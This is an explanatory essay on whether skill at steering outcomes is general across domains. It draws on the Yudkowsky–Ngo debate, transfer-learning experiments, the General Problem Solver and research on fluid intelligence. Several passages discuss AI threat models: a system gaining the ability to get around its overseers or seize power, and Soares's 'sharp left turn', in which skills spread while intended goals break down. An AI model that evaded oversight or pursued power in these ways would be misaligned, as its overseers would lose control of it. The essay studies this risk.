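# Is skill at steering outcomes general across domains?

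## What does it mean to call steering a general skill?

Steering means choosing actions to bring about a particular outcome. A cook steers towards a dinner, a chess player towards checkmate, and a lawyer towards a signed contract. Psychologists have asked since at least 1901 whether practice at one task makes people better at another, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same about machines. Some writers on the risks of AI think skill at steering is general, meaning that a mind that becomes good enough at bringing about outcomes in one field has learned something that works in most others. Their critics think competence depends mostly on knowing the particular field.

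This sense of the word "steering" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction.

### Steering and prediction

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, just as an engine can be defined as anything that turns other energy into motion. They divide that work into prediction and steering. Prediction is forming accurate expectations of what one will observe. Steering covers decision-making, design, getting around obstacles, and planning, which means working out how to steer before acting. A thermostat steers without planning. They note in *The Road to Wanting* that if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will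 run the heater forever, because nothing in it predicts consequences, compares possible actions or learns from failure.

Prediction has a single standard of success. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 80% likely. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever then happens, she can expect an average of 0.68 by reporting 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2; the supplement's figure of 0.64 omits the second term) and 0.8 by claiming that rain is certain. If her score is the logarithm of that probability, she does best by reporting 80%. Good predictors with the same information therefore tend to converge on the same forecast, but good steerers may aim for different outcomes because steering has a free parameter, the destination. Equally skilled generals, for example, can fight for opposite ends. Yet much of the skill may be independent of the destination, as Yudkowsky and Soares grant in a footnote: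 an instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where the pupil will want to go.

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of strong steering in a narrow domain is Stockfish, a chess program that finds moves leading to checkmate whatever a human opponent tries. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version worked. People had given it values for the pieces, pawn structure and king safety, and it searched 70 million positions a second, using chess-specific rules of thumb to skip some lines of play. It could not plan a shopping trip, because no part of it represented a shop. So very high skill at steering can exist without breadth, at least in a small closed world with fixed rules. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and any claim that steering is general has to be consistent with it.

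### Domains, transfer and the training of a language model

A domain is a family of tasks that share objects, rules and useful knowledge, such as chess, cooking or contract law. The boundaries between domains are a matter of judgement. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) both have kings, captures and checkmate, and one could reasonably count them as one domain or two.

Transfer is improvement in one task caused by training on another. Researchers call it far transfer when the tasks look different, and negative transfer when the earlier training makes performance worse. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list five ways to measure transfer, and two matter most here. A "jumpstart" is better performance on the new task before any training on it. "Time to threshold" is the amount of training a learner needs to reach a set level. Taylor and Stone also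 point out that researchers must decide whether to count the time spent on the earlier training. If a hundred hours on the first task cut the time needed to master the second from fifty hours to ten, the learner has saved time only if the first task was worth learning anyway.

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and the policy essay Keep the Future Human explains that training repeatedly adjusts those weights to improve a numerical score. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives a web-sized body of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, the same rule that encourages weather forecasters to report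 honest probabilities. The textbook Deep Learning with Python describes the result as a collection of millions of small text-processing programs, which a user can apply to a new problem by writing a prompt.

After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning (RL). It attempts tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the sort of output that scored well more likely. The score depends on whether an outcome came about, such as whether a program runs. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine Reason, describes language models as "prediction without steering" and credits any goal-setting to conventional software that engineers build around them. This fairly describes what pretraining rewards, but it leaves out RL.

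### Three readings of the claim

"Steering is general" can mean several different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

On the same-method reading, one learning or planning method works in many domains, with separate training in each. Daily practice under a teacher who corrects mistakes works for both the violin and tennis, but practising the violin does not teach someone to play tennis. The standard AI example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they adjusted the amount of random exploration to suit the number of legal moves. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program in under two, but the researchers trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning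 to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing AI, concludes that it is more precise to call AlphaZero three almost identical systems with three specialisms, since the network trained for Go cannot play chess. Dreamer, a reinforcement learning program, also used fixed settings to learn more than 150 tasks, with separate training for each. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which presents Dreamer, leaves it to future work to train one world model (an internal representation of how an environment responds to actions) across domains.

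The faster-learning reading is that a system skilled in one domain learns a new one with less training, as a pianist who takes up the organ needs fewer lessons than a beginner. An experiment in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) comes close to testing this. The researchers trained a network on one board game, trained it further on a second, and then played it against a network that had trained only on the second. Winning more than half the games meant that the earlier training had helped. Among games that a player wins by completing a line of pieces, transfer generally succeeded. From Diagonal Hex to Hex, two versions of one game, it often did harm: many win rates stayed far below 50% even after the further training. So a family resemblance between tasks is no guarantee. (The test measured strength after extra training, not hours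 saved, which makes it an indirect measure of faster learning.)

The direct-transfer reading makes the boldest claim, that a system skilled in one domain already performs well in another without training there. An everyday example would be someone who has managed building sites for years and then organises a large wedding well at the first attempt. In the same set of AI experiments, a network trained on Minishogi, which is shogi on a small board, won 97% of its evaluation games at full shogi without having trained on it. Networks from three shogi variants had win rates between 20% and 50% at Hasami Shogi, which uses shogi equipment but is a quite different game. Minishogi and shogi share their pieces and most of their rules, so the 97% result is transfer within what many people would call a single domain.

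Evidence for one reading may not support a stronger one. AlphaZero succeeded in three games, but each copy began from random weights, so training in chess cannot have shortened training in Go. Its success is therefore not evidence of faster learning. Earlier training can also halve the time to threshold without giving any jumpstart. The pianist may play the organ badly on the first day because of the pedals, yet be ready for a church service in half the usual time. Inferring a shorter time to threshold from a large jumpstart is safer, because a system that already does well in a new domain needs little training there.

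A system can also fail in a new domain because its inputs and outputs don't fit the task, even if it has relevant skill. As *Learning to Play* notes, engineers design AlphaZero's input and output layers by hand, and outputs that stand for points on a Go board cannot express a bishop's move. This is part of why a Go network cannot play chess, and it would hide anything the network had learned about planning ahead. Language models take in and produce text in every domain, so this obstacle mostly disappears and researchers can test direct transfer.

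### New goals and new environments

"General" can also mean either able to reach many goals within one environment or able to work in many environments. Definitions often don't separate the two. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), for instance, describes agents that act effectively "across diverse environments and tasks".

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* Two people move to a new town. Alice memorises the turns for each route she needs, such as the one to the hardware store. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere in town and find a way round the rush-hour traffic.

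The map gives Beth generality over goals, because she can use it to reach any address in town, including those she had never thought of visiting when she studied it. The map is useless in the next town. If she does well there, it will be because of something else, perhaps a knack for learning maps or a sense of how towns are usually laid out. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect Beth to be better at designing a street layout for another town. That may well be true, but it is a claim about generality over environments, which the map alone does not establish.

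They mostly mean generality across environments. They call an intelligence more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, and they advise asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. They admit that this is not a formal definition, though other researchers have proposed formal ones.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make the distinction exact. Their environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability *P* for each next state, given the present state and the action. A goal is a chain of up to *n* subgoals (intermediate states that the agent must reach in order), or a choice between such chains. They consider any agent whose chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. From nothing but the agent's choice of actions for different goals, they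 prove, an observer can work out every *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When an outcome has an even chance (*P* = 0.5) and the agent is optimal (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 with chains of 51 subgoals and at most 0.05 with chains of 201. The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Its choice shows which of the two it is more likely to achieve, and enough such choices give an estimate of the probability. In the town example, a driver who can reliably make any long sequence of stops must have the equivalent of a map in her head, however she got it. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have such a model. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, a condition that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes. The theorem also proves only that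 the agent's behaviour encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it.

Richens and colleagues combine this theorem with earlier work to show that handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. Suppose pressing a button in a house always turns on both a lamp and a heater. A resident who knows this can plan for light or for warmth without knowing whether the lamp's circuit triggers the heater or the heater's triggers the lamp. If somebody removes the lamp, she needs to know which it is to predict whether the button will still turn on the heater. Success at more and more goals in one unchanged environment is therefore weak evidence about what a system would do in a different one.

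### What "inherently" adds

Few people would deny that skill at steering sometimes spreads from one domain to another. The generalist view is the stronger claim that steering skill cannot reach a high level without becoming general. Yudkowsky holds this view because he expects problems that look different to require much of the same underlying mental work. The chess engine Stockfish shows that the claim cannot be true of every domain. Defenders of the view therefore have to limit it to domains too open or too varied for built-in knowledge and fast search to cover. They also need to specify those domains beforehand, because otherwise they could explain away each narrow success after the fact.

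The specialist view is that most competence consists of knowledge and skills tied to particular domains. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute applied a similar view to AI. He described general capability as a growing range of services, including the service of developing new services, with no need for a single agent at the centre. *Book Review* (2019), an essay on the report, illustrated this by saying that Google Translate and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, were two different AIs and that nobody had a reason to write one that did both jobs.

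That example is out of date, since a single chatbot now translates, writes code and does mathematics. But this breadth does not refute the specialist view, because a system with ten thousand separate skills can pass the same tests as a system with one widely usable skill, until a test includes a task that neither has practised. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allowed, in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), that the models of that summer might be making up for a missing component of general intelligence with massive amounts of practice and memorisation.

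On the conditional view, steering becomes general when training is varied enough and can stay narrow when it is not. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives this view some support, because an agent needs a world model to be competent at a sufficiently varied set of goals but not to be competent at immediate goals. However, the theorem supports the view only within a single environment.

Companies train AI systems to excel at mathematics or programming, where a computer can easily check the answers. The practical question is whether such a system could also plan in areas nobody trained it for, such as negotiating a deal, running a laboratory or getting around the people who oversee it. If the generalist view is right, a developer who trains a system hard enough on mathematics will also give it these other abilities, intentionally or not. If the specialist view is right, the developer can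 keep out a dangerous ability by leaving its domain out of the training. On the conditional view, the outcome depends on the mix of training tasks.

How much warning people get before a system can steer outcomes in a new domain depends on the sense in which the skill is general. If only the training method is general, someone has to train the system in the new domain, and can choose not to. If skill in one domain speeds up learning in another, the system needs less training, perhaps only a little practice on the job. If the skill transfers directly, the system has the ability before anyone has thought to test for it.

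## How does the argument for generality run, and how do its critics answer?

Yudkowsky thinks that a system trained hard enough at one difficult task will usually pick up skills that also work on others. In September 2021 he defended this view against Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who expected that a system could more easily have some abilities without others. They debated in a chat room on two days, with Soares as moderator, and allowed the full transcript to be published. They had in mind OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which could handle some reasoning tasks but soon became incoherent on anything long.

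Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one point as his main argument, since he had picked his points to meet Ngo's particular doubts. Put in order, they amount to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hard tasks require planning.
2. Planning uses the same operations in every domain.
3. Training on hard tasks finds a reusable version of those operations before it finds a separate version for each domain.
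4. So a system that gains skill in one domain has that skill available in others.

"Available" covers both direct transfer and faster learning, and Yudkowsky's remarks support both readings. Some of his examples involve a system that can do the new task immediately, while elsewhere in the debate he said that generality comes from being able to learn new domains.

He also hedged the conclusion. When Ngo summarised him as saying that a powerful search process "is so general", he changed the words to "is by default so general". He said that hardly anything is true of every mind someone could build, and that his claim was about the systems that present training methods are likely to produce first. Because this claim is weaker than the strict generalist view, on which high skill at steering cannot be narrow, a single narrow success does not refute it.

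### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky describes solving a hard problem as searching through many possible actions for one whose result scores well. He applied this description even to pure mathematics, which Ngo had suggested a machine might master without having goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that mathematicians pursue subtheorems on the way to a theorem, much as other people pursue subgoals. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes relies on first showing that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Someone who renews a passport before booking a flight divides a problem in the same way.

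Yudkowsky explained premise 2 by comparing different tasks to driving cars of different colours. Suppose engineers train a system to drive using only red cars. It will also be able to drive blue cars, because nothing it has learned about brakes, bends and traffic depends on the paint. The engineers could try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but leaving them out of the training would not prevent it from gaining the ability. He thinks many tasks that look quite different to people are as similar in the skills they require as driving a red car and driving a blue one.

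The comparison clarifies the claim but gives no evidence for it. Everybody knows that a car's colour doesn't affect how it drives, but Ngo's question was whether proving theorems and outwitting people are as similar as driving a red car and a blue one. A sceptic could say they are more like driving a car and flying a helicopter. A driver learning to fly keeps a few habits, such as watching for obstacles, but has to learn the rest. Skill can also fail to transfer between tasks that look alike. In the board-game experiments, training on Diagonal Hex often made a network worse at Hex.

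Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know how an ability works will think it more separate from other abilities than it is. Someone who has never looked inside a refrigerator or an air conditioner might think they have nothing in common, though both use a compressor to move heat. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, if Ngo knew what people reuse from their reasoning about handaxes and about each other when they prove theorems, he would find it easier to believe that skill at proving theorems could carry over to those other kinds of reasoning.

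Ngo answered that ignorance of mechanisms also makes us lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears and the brain areas that serve them, he said, would be too quick to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Ignorance is therefore no reason to prefer either view, and anyone defending premise 2 has to say which operations the domains share. Yudkowsky said that he had tried to explain this before without much luck, and that people might need to work through exercises he had not yet managed to write.

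### Understanding without pursuing goals

Ngo also attacked premise 1, that hard tasks require planning. Systems trained mainly to predict, he suggested, would by default lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals, so a machine might understand the world far better than we do and still be poor at changing it. He took GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could reason a little while pursuing very little. (He also thought that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky over the economist Robin Hanson. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson had expected AI to need training in many specific domains that would not generalise.)

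Ngo also gave the example of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, which recognises a mouse without looking for any action to take. Yudkowsky accepted this but said that no animal is only a visual cortex. A cat also has to find the movements that will catch the mouse, and if it misses, small changes in its brain make the next attempt a little better.

Ngo then described a system that receives a situation and a goal, writes out a plan, and does nothing more. He said that it reasons about how to reach a goal without having one of its own. Yudkowsky thought that such a system might be somewhat safer, but that a single line of code would remove the difference by giving it the real world as its situation and carrying out whatever it writes. On the question of generality, Yudkowsky has the stronger argument, because a system whose plans work is already skilled at steering,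 even if it never acts on them. Ngo's distinction matters more for predicting whether a system would use its skill unasked.

That leaves pure prediction, which can be very hard even though nobody asks for a plan. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, solved a problem that some people in 2008 had doubted even a superintelligence could solve, and it was far from being a general intelligence. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if designing molecular machines were the same kind of problem, people might safely do it with the next AlphaFold. He did not believe it was, and said that anyone with a specific account of why no program can design such machines yet would see that the task takes different kinds of thinking. So premise 1 is plausible for hard tasks that involve bringing something about, but doubtful for hard tasks in general.

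### How much causal reasoning a task needs

Yudkowsky ranked the intellectual tasks that Ngo proposed by how much they involve the real world. A theorem prover need not represent anything outside mathematics. A scientist has to form hypotheses about what causes her observations. If she also designs experiments, she has to plan, because she needs a set-up whose result depends on which hypothesis is true. A system that only analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran falls somewhere between the theorem prover and the experimenter. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system would be meaningfully less involved with the real world than an active scientist.

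Ngo saw no sharp boundaries between these tasks. He said that a system can have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about how to affect the world, and that the amount may depend on its training data. Reading a file of collider results takes a little, and running a company takes a great deal. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the underlying facilities. In the sixteenth century, making one mRNA vaccine would have been nearly as hard as making a hundred million, since nobody had the knowledge or equipment to make the first. Ngo agreed about the facilities but still thought a system could have a shallow version of them.

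Ngo gave the example of an agent trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It becomes very good at them, but when left to run for a month it forgets what it was doing, because it never needed a long memory and so never acquired one. If Ngo is right, premise 2 is too simple, since a month-long plan requires a long memory and an afternoon's plan does not. The example also counts against premise 3, because the agent developed only the abilities its training rewarded.

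In reply, Yudkowsky cited Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold extension and said that a hundredfold one would surprise him a little. His own example, going from three hours of work to a month of 160 working hours, is an increase of about fiftyfold. But the two cases are not much alike, because a model that can take in a longer text does not have to keep a project on course while things go wrong.

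### The theorem prover that stays narrow

Yudkowsky's largest concession was that a shallow mind might be able to prove a deep mathematical conjecture. He imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. He said that one plausible route was to try to build a mind that had learned a huge number of patterns in mathematical proofs by playing against itself, and that searched very widely for a proof. It would never grasp mathematics as abstractly as people do. He was not sure that this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

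Such a prover would fit premise 1, because it would search for a chain of steps that leads to the theorem. But it would choose which step to try next using only patterns in proofs, which would not help it run a shop. Yudkowsky therefore allowed an exception to premise 3 for at least one task just beyond human reach. The 2016 version of Stockfish was roughly such a system, although its patterns came from people. He thought the exception would not extend to profitable work in the open world. He once called a narrow designer of molecular machines, built from overlapping shallow patterns, one of the more plausible miracles that could save us.

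The two men also agreed that shallow patterns can be told from deeper ones by giving the system a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. A shallow model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but be unable to give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have liked to use this example, but that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had shown the two abilities to be very close. This finding is a small piece of evidence for premise 3, and it came from the kind of system he considered shallow.

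In a later exchange, Ngo questioned more closely what counts as a "hard" task. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an essay written as a conversation, defends Yudkowsky with a thought experiment about a list of every possible plan for curing cancer. According to the essay, most of the plans that would work involve agents who choose actions for their consequences and gather resources as they go. Ngo replied in the comments that one could replace "cure cancer" throughout with "beat a chess grandmaster", "solve the Riemann hypothesis" or "take over the galaxy" without changing the structure of the argument. The conclusion is false for chess, since narrow programs do beat grandmasters. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, but he asked why curing cancer should be like that case rather than like chess.

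A commenter suggested that a task becomes dangerous when it is both tricky and entangled with the real world. Ngo asked why the threshold should be that degree of trickiness rather than half or ten times as much, and nobody could tell him. This is a serious gap in premise 1. Chess is hard for people because evolution did not prepare us for it, so difficulty for people is a poor measure of how much general planning a task requires. Without a better measure, a defender of the argument can say afterwards that any task a narrow system has managed wasn't really hard.

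Ngo argued in the same comments from comparative advantage. Human intelligence is general, he wrote, but better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI that does groundbreaking science might have the opposite strengths and be much worse at seizing power than at research. He conceded that this would no longer be reassuring once systems became good enough at everything. In the 2021 debate Yudkowsky had already doubted that such an imbalance persists at the highest levels of ability, and had mentioned John von Neumann, who made great contributions to mathematics but also had opinions about politics and helped to develop the theory of utility. But von Neumann had spent his life among people and so had plenty of training in both fields, which makes his case weak evidence about a machine trained only on theorems.

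### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares presented a more dramatic version of the conclusion, which he called the "sharp left turn". He wrote that at some point a system's abilities will start to work far outside its training conditions, in physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for the tasks it performs most skillfully.

Soares's reason is a version of premise 3. Good capabilities, he wrote, form something like a well that a system slides into from many starting points, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compared these lessons to arithmetic, where the same few laws apply whether four people pool apples or coins and divide them between two of the group. However, a system's skill does not determine its goals, and he saw no similar well that would pull it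 towards the goals its makers intended. He therefore expected its skills to spread and its good behaviour to break down. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. Both positions are compatible with the claim that skills spread.

The statement that capabilities "generalise together" combines several claims, which *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates. The basic claim is that a system's abilities could carry over to many new domains without special tuning. Two optional additions are that this could happen in all those domains at the same time, and that it could happen in a sudden jump. Premises 1 to 3 support only the basic claim, because a planner that could in principle work everywhere may still have to wait for the relevant knowledge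 in each field. The paper suggests that a jump could happen if one missing skill is holding a system back in many domains. Its performance would then improve in all of them soon after it acquired that skill, just as a child who learns to read gets better at history and geography in the same year.

Soares wrote that he was stating his position, not arguing for it, and that he expected most sceptics to stay unconvinced until it was too late. His post so adds an explanation to the 2021 debate but no new evidence. The explanation also depends on varied training, because even if "many different training scenarios" all teach the same lessons, a system trained in only one might learn them in a form that works only there.

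### When a shared planner is cheaper

In 2021 Yudkowsky gave Ngo a reason for premise 3. He said that some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to use overlapping patterns. Many kinds of search will therefore find the shared patterns before they find a separate solution for each subproblem.

An example with invented numbers shows when this holds. Suppose a network has to plan in *n* domains. A planner that works in only one domain takes *c* units of training effort or network space, so *n* separate planners take *n* × *c*. A shared planner takes *s* units to build, plus *a* units per domain to connect it to the objects and rules there, for a total of *s* + *n* × *a*. Let *s* be 100, *c* be 30 and *a* be 10.

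| Number of domains | Separate planners | Shared planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 110 |
| 3 | 90 | 130 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 |
| 6 | 180 | 160 |
| 20 | 600 | 300 |

Sharing a planner across domains takes the same resources as building separate ones at five domains, and fewer only above that. In general, sharing takes fewer resources when *n* is greater than *s* / (*c* − *a*). Training in a single domain would favour the shared planner only if *s* + *a* were less than *c*, meaning that the general tool took fewer resources to build than the narrow one. Red and blue cars come close to this, because a system that can drive cars of any colour takes no more resources to build than one that can drive only red ones. The imagined prover of the ABC conjecture is at the other extreme, because its patterns are easy to memorise and its abstractions are hard to find.

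A defender of premise 3 could fairly object that *n* should count kinds of subproblem rather than fields. Running a company involves bargaining, budgeting, hiring and predicting what competitors will do, so that job alone might already be past the break-even point. The same may be true of any work in the open world, which is where Yudkowsky expected generality to appear. But the shared planner then only has to work for the subproblems it was trained on. A system trained on twenty kinds of algebra problem saves a good deal by using one planner for all of them, but it saves nothing more if that planner would also work for dealing with people.

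The order of training matters too. A system that meets its domains one at a time, and always takes the next step that needs the fewest resources, will never build the shared planner. At the sixth domain it has already used 150 units on five separate planners, and adding another takes 30, while starting a shared one takes 110. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, also works by small local improvements, so it does not always find the solution that needs the fewest resources overall. Mixing the domains from the start makes the shared solution easier to reach.

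Economy therefore favours a general planner only when training spans several domains, as one would expect on the conditional view. Pretraining gives a language model text from a great many domains at once, so *n* is large from the beginning. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics alone adds no new pressure of this kind towards generality, although it could still strengthen a shared planner that the model already has.

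## Which parts of steering could be the same in every domain?

Yudkowsky's second premise is that planning uses the same operations in every domain, but he never gave Ngo a list of them. Six operations are plausible candidates, and a household repair can involve all six. Suppose a washing machine stops with water in the drum, and its owner wants it working by Saturday. She has to keep pursuing that aim through a busy week (holding a goal). She decides to get the water out first (setting a subgoal), and foresees that opening the filter will flood the floor unless she puts a tray under it (looking ahead). When the pump hums but the water doesn't drain, she judges she is halfway to finding the fault (judging partial progress). She sees a drip from a hose she has refitted and tightens the clip (repairing an error). She also looks up the code on the display (seeking missing information).

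| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | Knowledge it needs from the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a goal | An aim or instruction, and the present situation | Behaviour that still serves the aim | How to recognise the moments when the aim applies |
| Setting subgoals | The present state, the goal and the possible actions | An intermediate state to aim for | Which actions change what, and what each requires |
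| Looking ahead | A state and a possible action | A predicted next state | How the environment responds |
| Judging partial progress | An unfinished state | An estimate of how promising it is | Which features of unfinished work lead to success |
| Noticing and repairing errors | A result and a standard to check it against | Acceptance or a correction | What a correct result looks like, and what else to try |
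| Seeking missing information | Rival possibilities and the available tests | A question or a test | How likely each possibility is, and what each test would show |

A procedure can be general even if it needs different knowledge in every domain. Long division uses the same steps for different numbers, but somebody has to supply the numbers. The six operations differ a good deal in how much of the skill lies in the procedure and how much in the knowledge it needs.

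### Subgoals and the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon turned the setting of subgoals into a computer program in the late 1950s. They called it the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Its method, means-ends analysis, goes like this:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and find a difference.
2. Choose an operator, meaning a permitted action, that reduces that kind of difference.
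3. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it. If they don't, make them a subgoal and start again at step 1 with the subgoal in place of the goal.
4. After reaching a subgoal, go back to the operator that needed it, and continue until no difference remains.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle small enough to work through. A small, a medium and a large disk are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on peg C, using peg B as a spare, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

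The most important difference is that the large disk is on A and should be on C. The operator that removes this difference is moving the large disk to C, and its precondition is that the other two disks are on B. Moving the medium disk to B therefore becomes a subgoal. Its precondition is that the small disk is neither on top of the medium disk nor on B, so moving the small disk to C becomes a further subgoal. Nothing blocks that move, so the small disk goes to C and the medium disk to B. The small disk then moves to B, which clears C for the large disk. Once the large disk is on C, the small disk moves to A so that the medium disk can move to C, and then the small disk moves to C. This takes seven moves, the fewest possible.

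None of the four steps of the method is specific to disks. But whoever sets up the problem has to give the program the legal moves, what each one requires, which kinds of difference to look for, and which operators reduce each kind. GPS kept the last of these in a table of connections. The program also needs a ranking of which differences matter most. If it dealt with the small disk first, then the medium one, then the large one, the same method would take eleven moves.

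Hardly any of this information is useful in symbolic logic, where GPS also worked. In one run the program had to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The differences between the two include the order of the terms and the words that connect them. One operator swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or", and another replaces "if not P, then Q" with "P or Q". A programmer who moved GPS from disks to logic kept the method but had to write a new list of operators and a new table. Course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, describe GPS as a general mechanism that still needed "domain-specific knowledge" of each new field. Supplying such knowledge later became a main concern of AI research, in programs called expert systems.

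Means-ends analysis may also describe how people think. The psychologist John Anderson took this view in *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993), but added that the account must explain why people get better with practice. His own theory explains this by assigning a strength to each of many if-then rules. If practice mostly strengthens rules such as "if the terms are in the wrong order, swap them", most of the improvement will stay in the field people practiced in, even though the method that uses the rules is the same everywhere.

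### Keeping track of goals

Someone who knows every legal move in the Tower of Hanoi can still fail by losing track of her subgoals. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, asked whether the ability to keep track of subgoals also affects performance on Raven's matrices, a test that looks quite different. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The test-taker works out the rules by which the figures vary and picks the missing figure from eight options.

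Researchers taught 45 students a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, clearing the way for the largest disk, so that nobody had to discover it. The students then solved puzzles with more and more disks, while a computer signalled each wrong move and made them take it back. Their errors on the puzzles and on Raven's matrices correlated at 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Among the 34 students with the higher matrix scores, the correlation was 0.57. Students also made more errors on moves that required new subgoals, and the increase was steeper for those who did worse on the matrices.

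In a separate experiment, 12 students solved matrix problems while talking aloud, and an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. All of them split the problems up and worked out one rule at a time. The students therefore differed little in whether they set subgoals, and the difficulty came from having many to manage. Problems with a single rule had an average error rate of 16%, and those with three or four had 59%. (College students may not be typical here. O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, cite recent research suggesting that the ability to break a problem into parts does limit how well adults reason.)

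Carpenter and colleagues then wrote two programs that solve the matrices. FAIRAVEN tried to confirm all the rules at once and solved 23 of 34 problems, the median score of the 12 students. BETTERAVEN added a goal monitor that made it work on one rule at a time, recorded what it had finished and let it go back after a false start. It could also handle more abstract rules, and it solved 32 problems. To find out which additions mattered, the researchers impaired BETTERAVEN in different ways. When they let rules displace goals from its memory, it solved 4 to 11 fewer problems, depending on how many rules it could hold before that happened. When they left the goal monitor intact but deleted the rule for an element that appears in only two of a row's three cells, it solved 9 fewer.

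So in this program, a single piece of knowledge about the test helped about as much as a good memory for goals. The researchers had also supplied all the rules and a hand-coded description of every picture, as Newell and his colleagues had supplied GPS with its tables. Unsworth and Engle (2005) describe studies that cast doubt on the memory explanation in people. If people fail hard problems because they lose track of goals, working memory should matter more as problems get harder, but those studies suggested that difficulty contributed little to the link between working memory and performance. We also can't conclude from the correlation of 0.77 that goal-tracking is the shared ingredient, because the taught strategy also requires some abstraction, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged.

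### Knowing the goal and failing to act on it

People can remember a goal and still fail to act on it. The neuroscientist John Duncan devised a task, described in *Binet's Error*, in which people watch pairs of letters and digits flash past. They have to read out only the letters on the right, and switch sides when a certain cue appears. When tested, they show that they understand and remember these instructions, yet they often fail to follow them. Psychologists call this goal neglect, and first noticed it in patients with damage to the frontal lobes.

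People in this task seem to be overloaded by the whole set of instructions, including parts they don't need at the time. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, found that performance on the task predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, better than several standard tests of memory span did. They propose that any task requires a person to build a mental control program that keeps the task's parts separate and puts them together in the right order. If they are right, people use at least one component of steering for everything new they do.

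Brain scans give this idea some physical support. Duncan and others have identified a set of frontal and parietal regions, the multiple-demand network, that becomes active during many kinds of difficult task. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* reports scans of 60 young adults doing 12 tasks from an intelligence test. The overlap between the brain areas active in any two tasks averaged 0.8, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual* reports an experiment in which nine people compared each item in a series with one shown earlier. Making them remember further back raised activity in one prefrontal region whether the items were letters, faces, scenes or words. Two neighbouring regions, one linked to language, showed no significant increase for any of these.

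People with more damage to the multiple-demand network lose more fluid intelligence, according to *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, whereas damage to nearby language regions does not predict such a loss. This evidence, which scans of healthy people cannot provide, suggests that reasoning depends on the network and that the network does more than become active whenever people make an effort.

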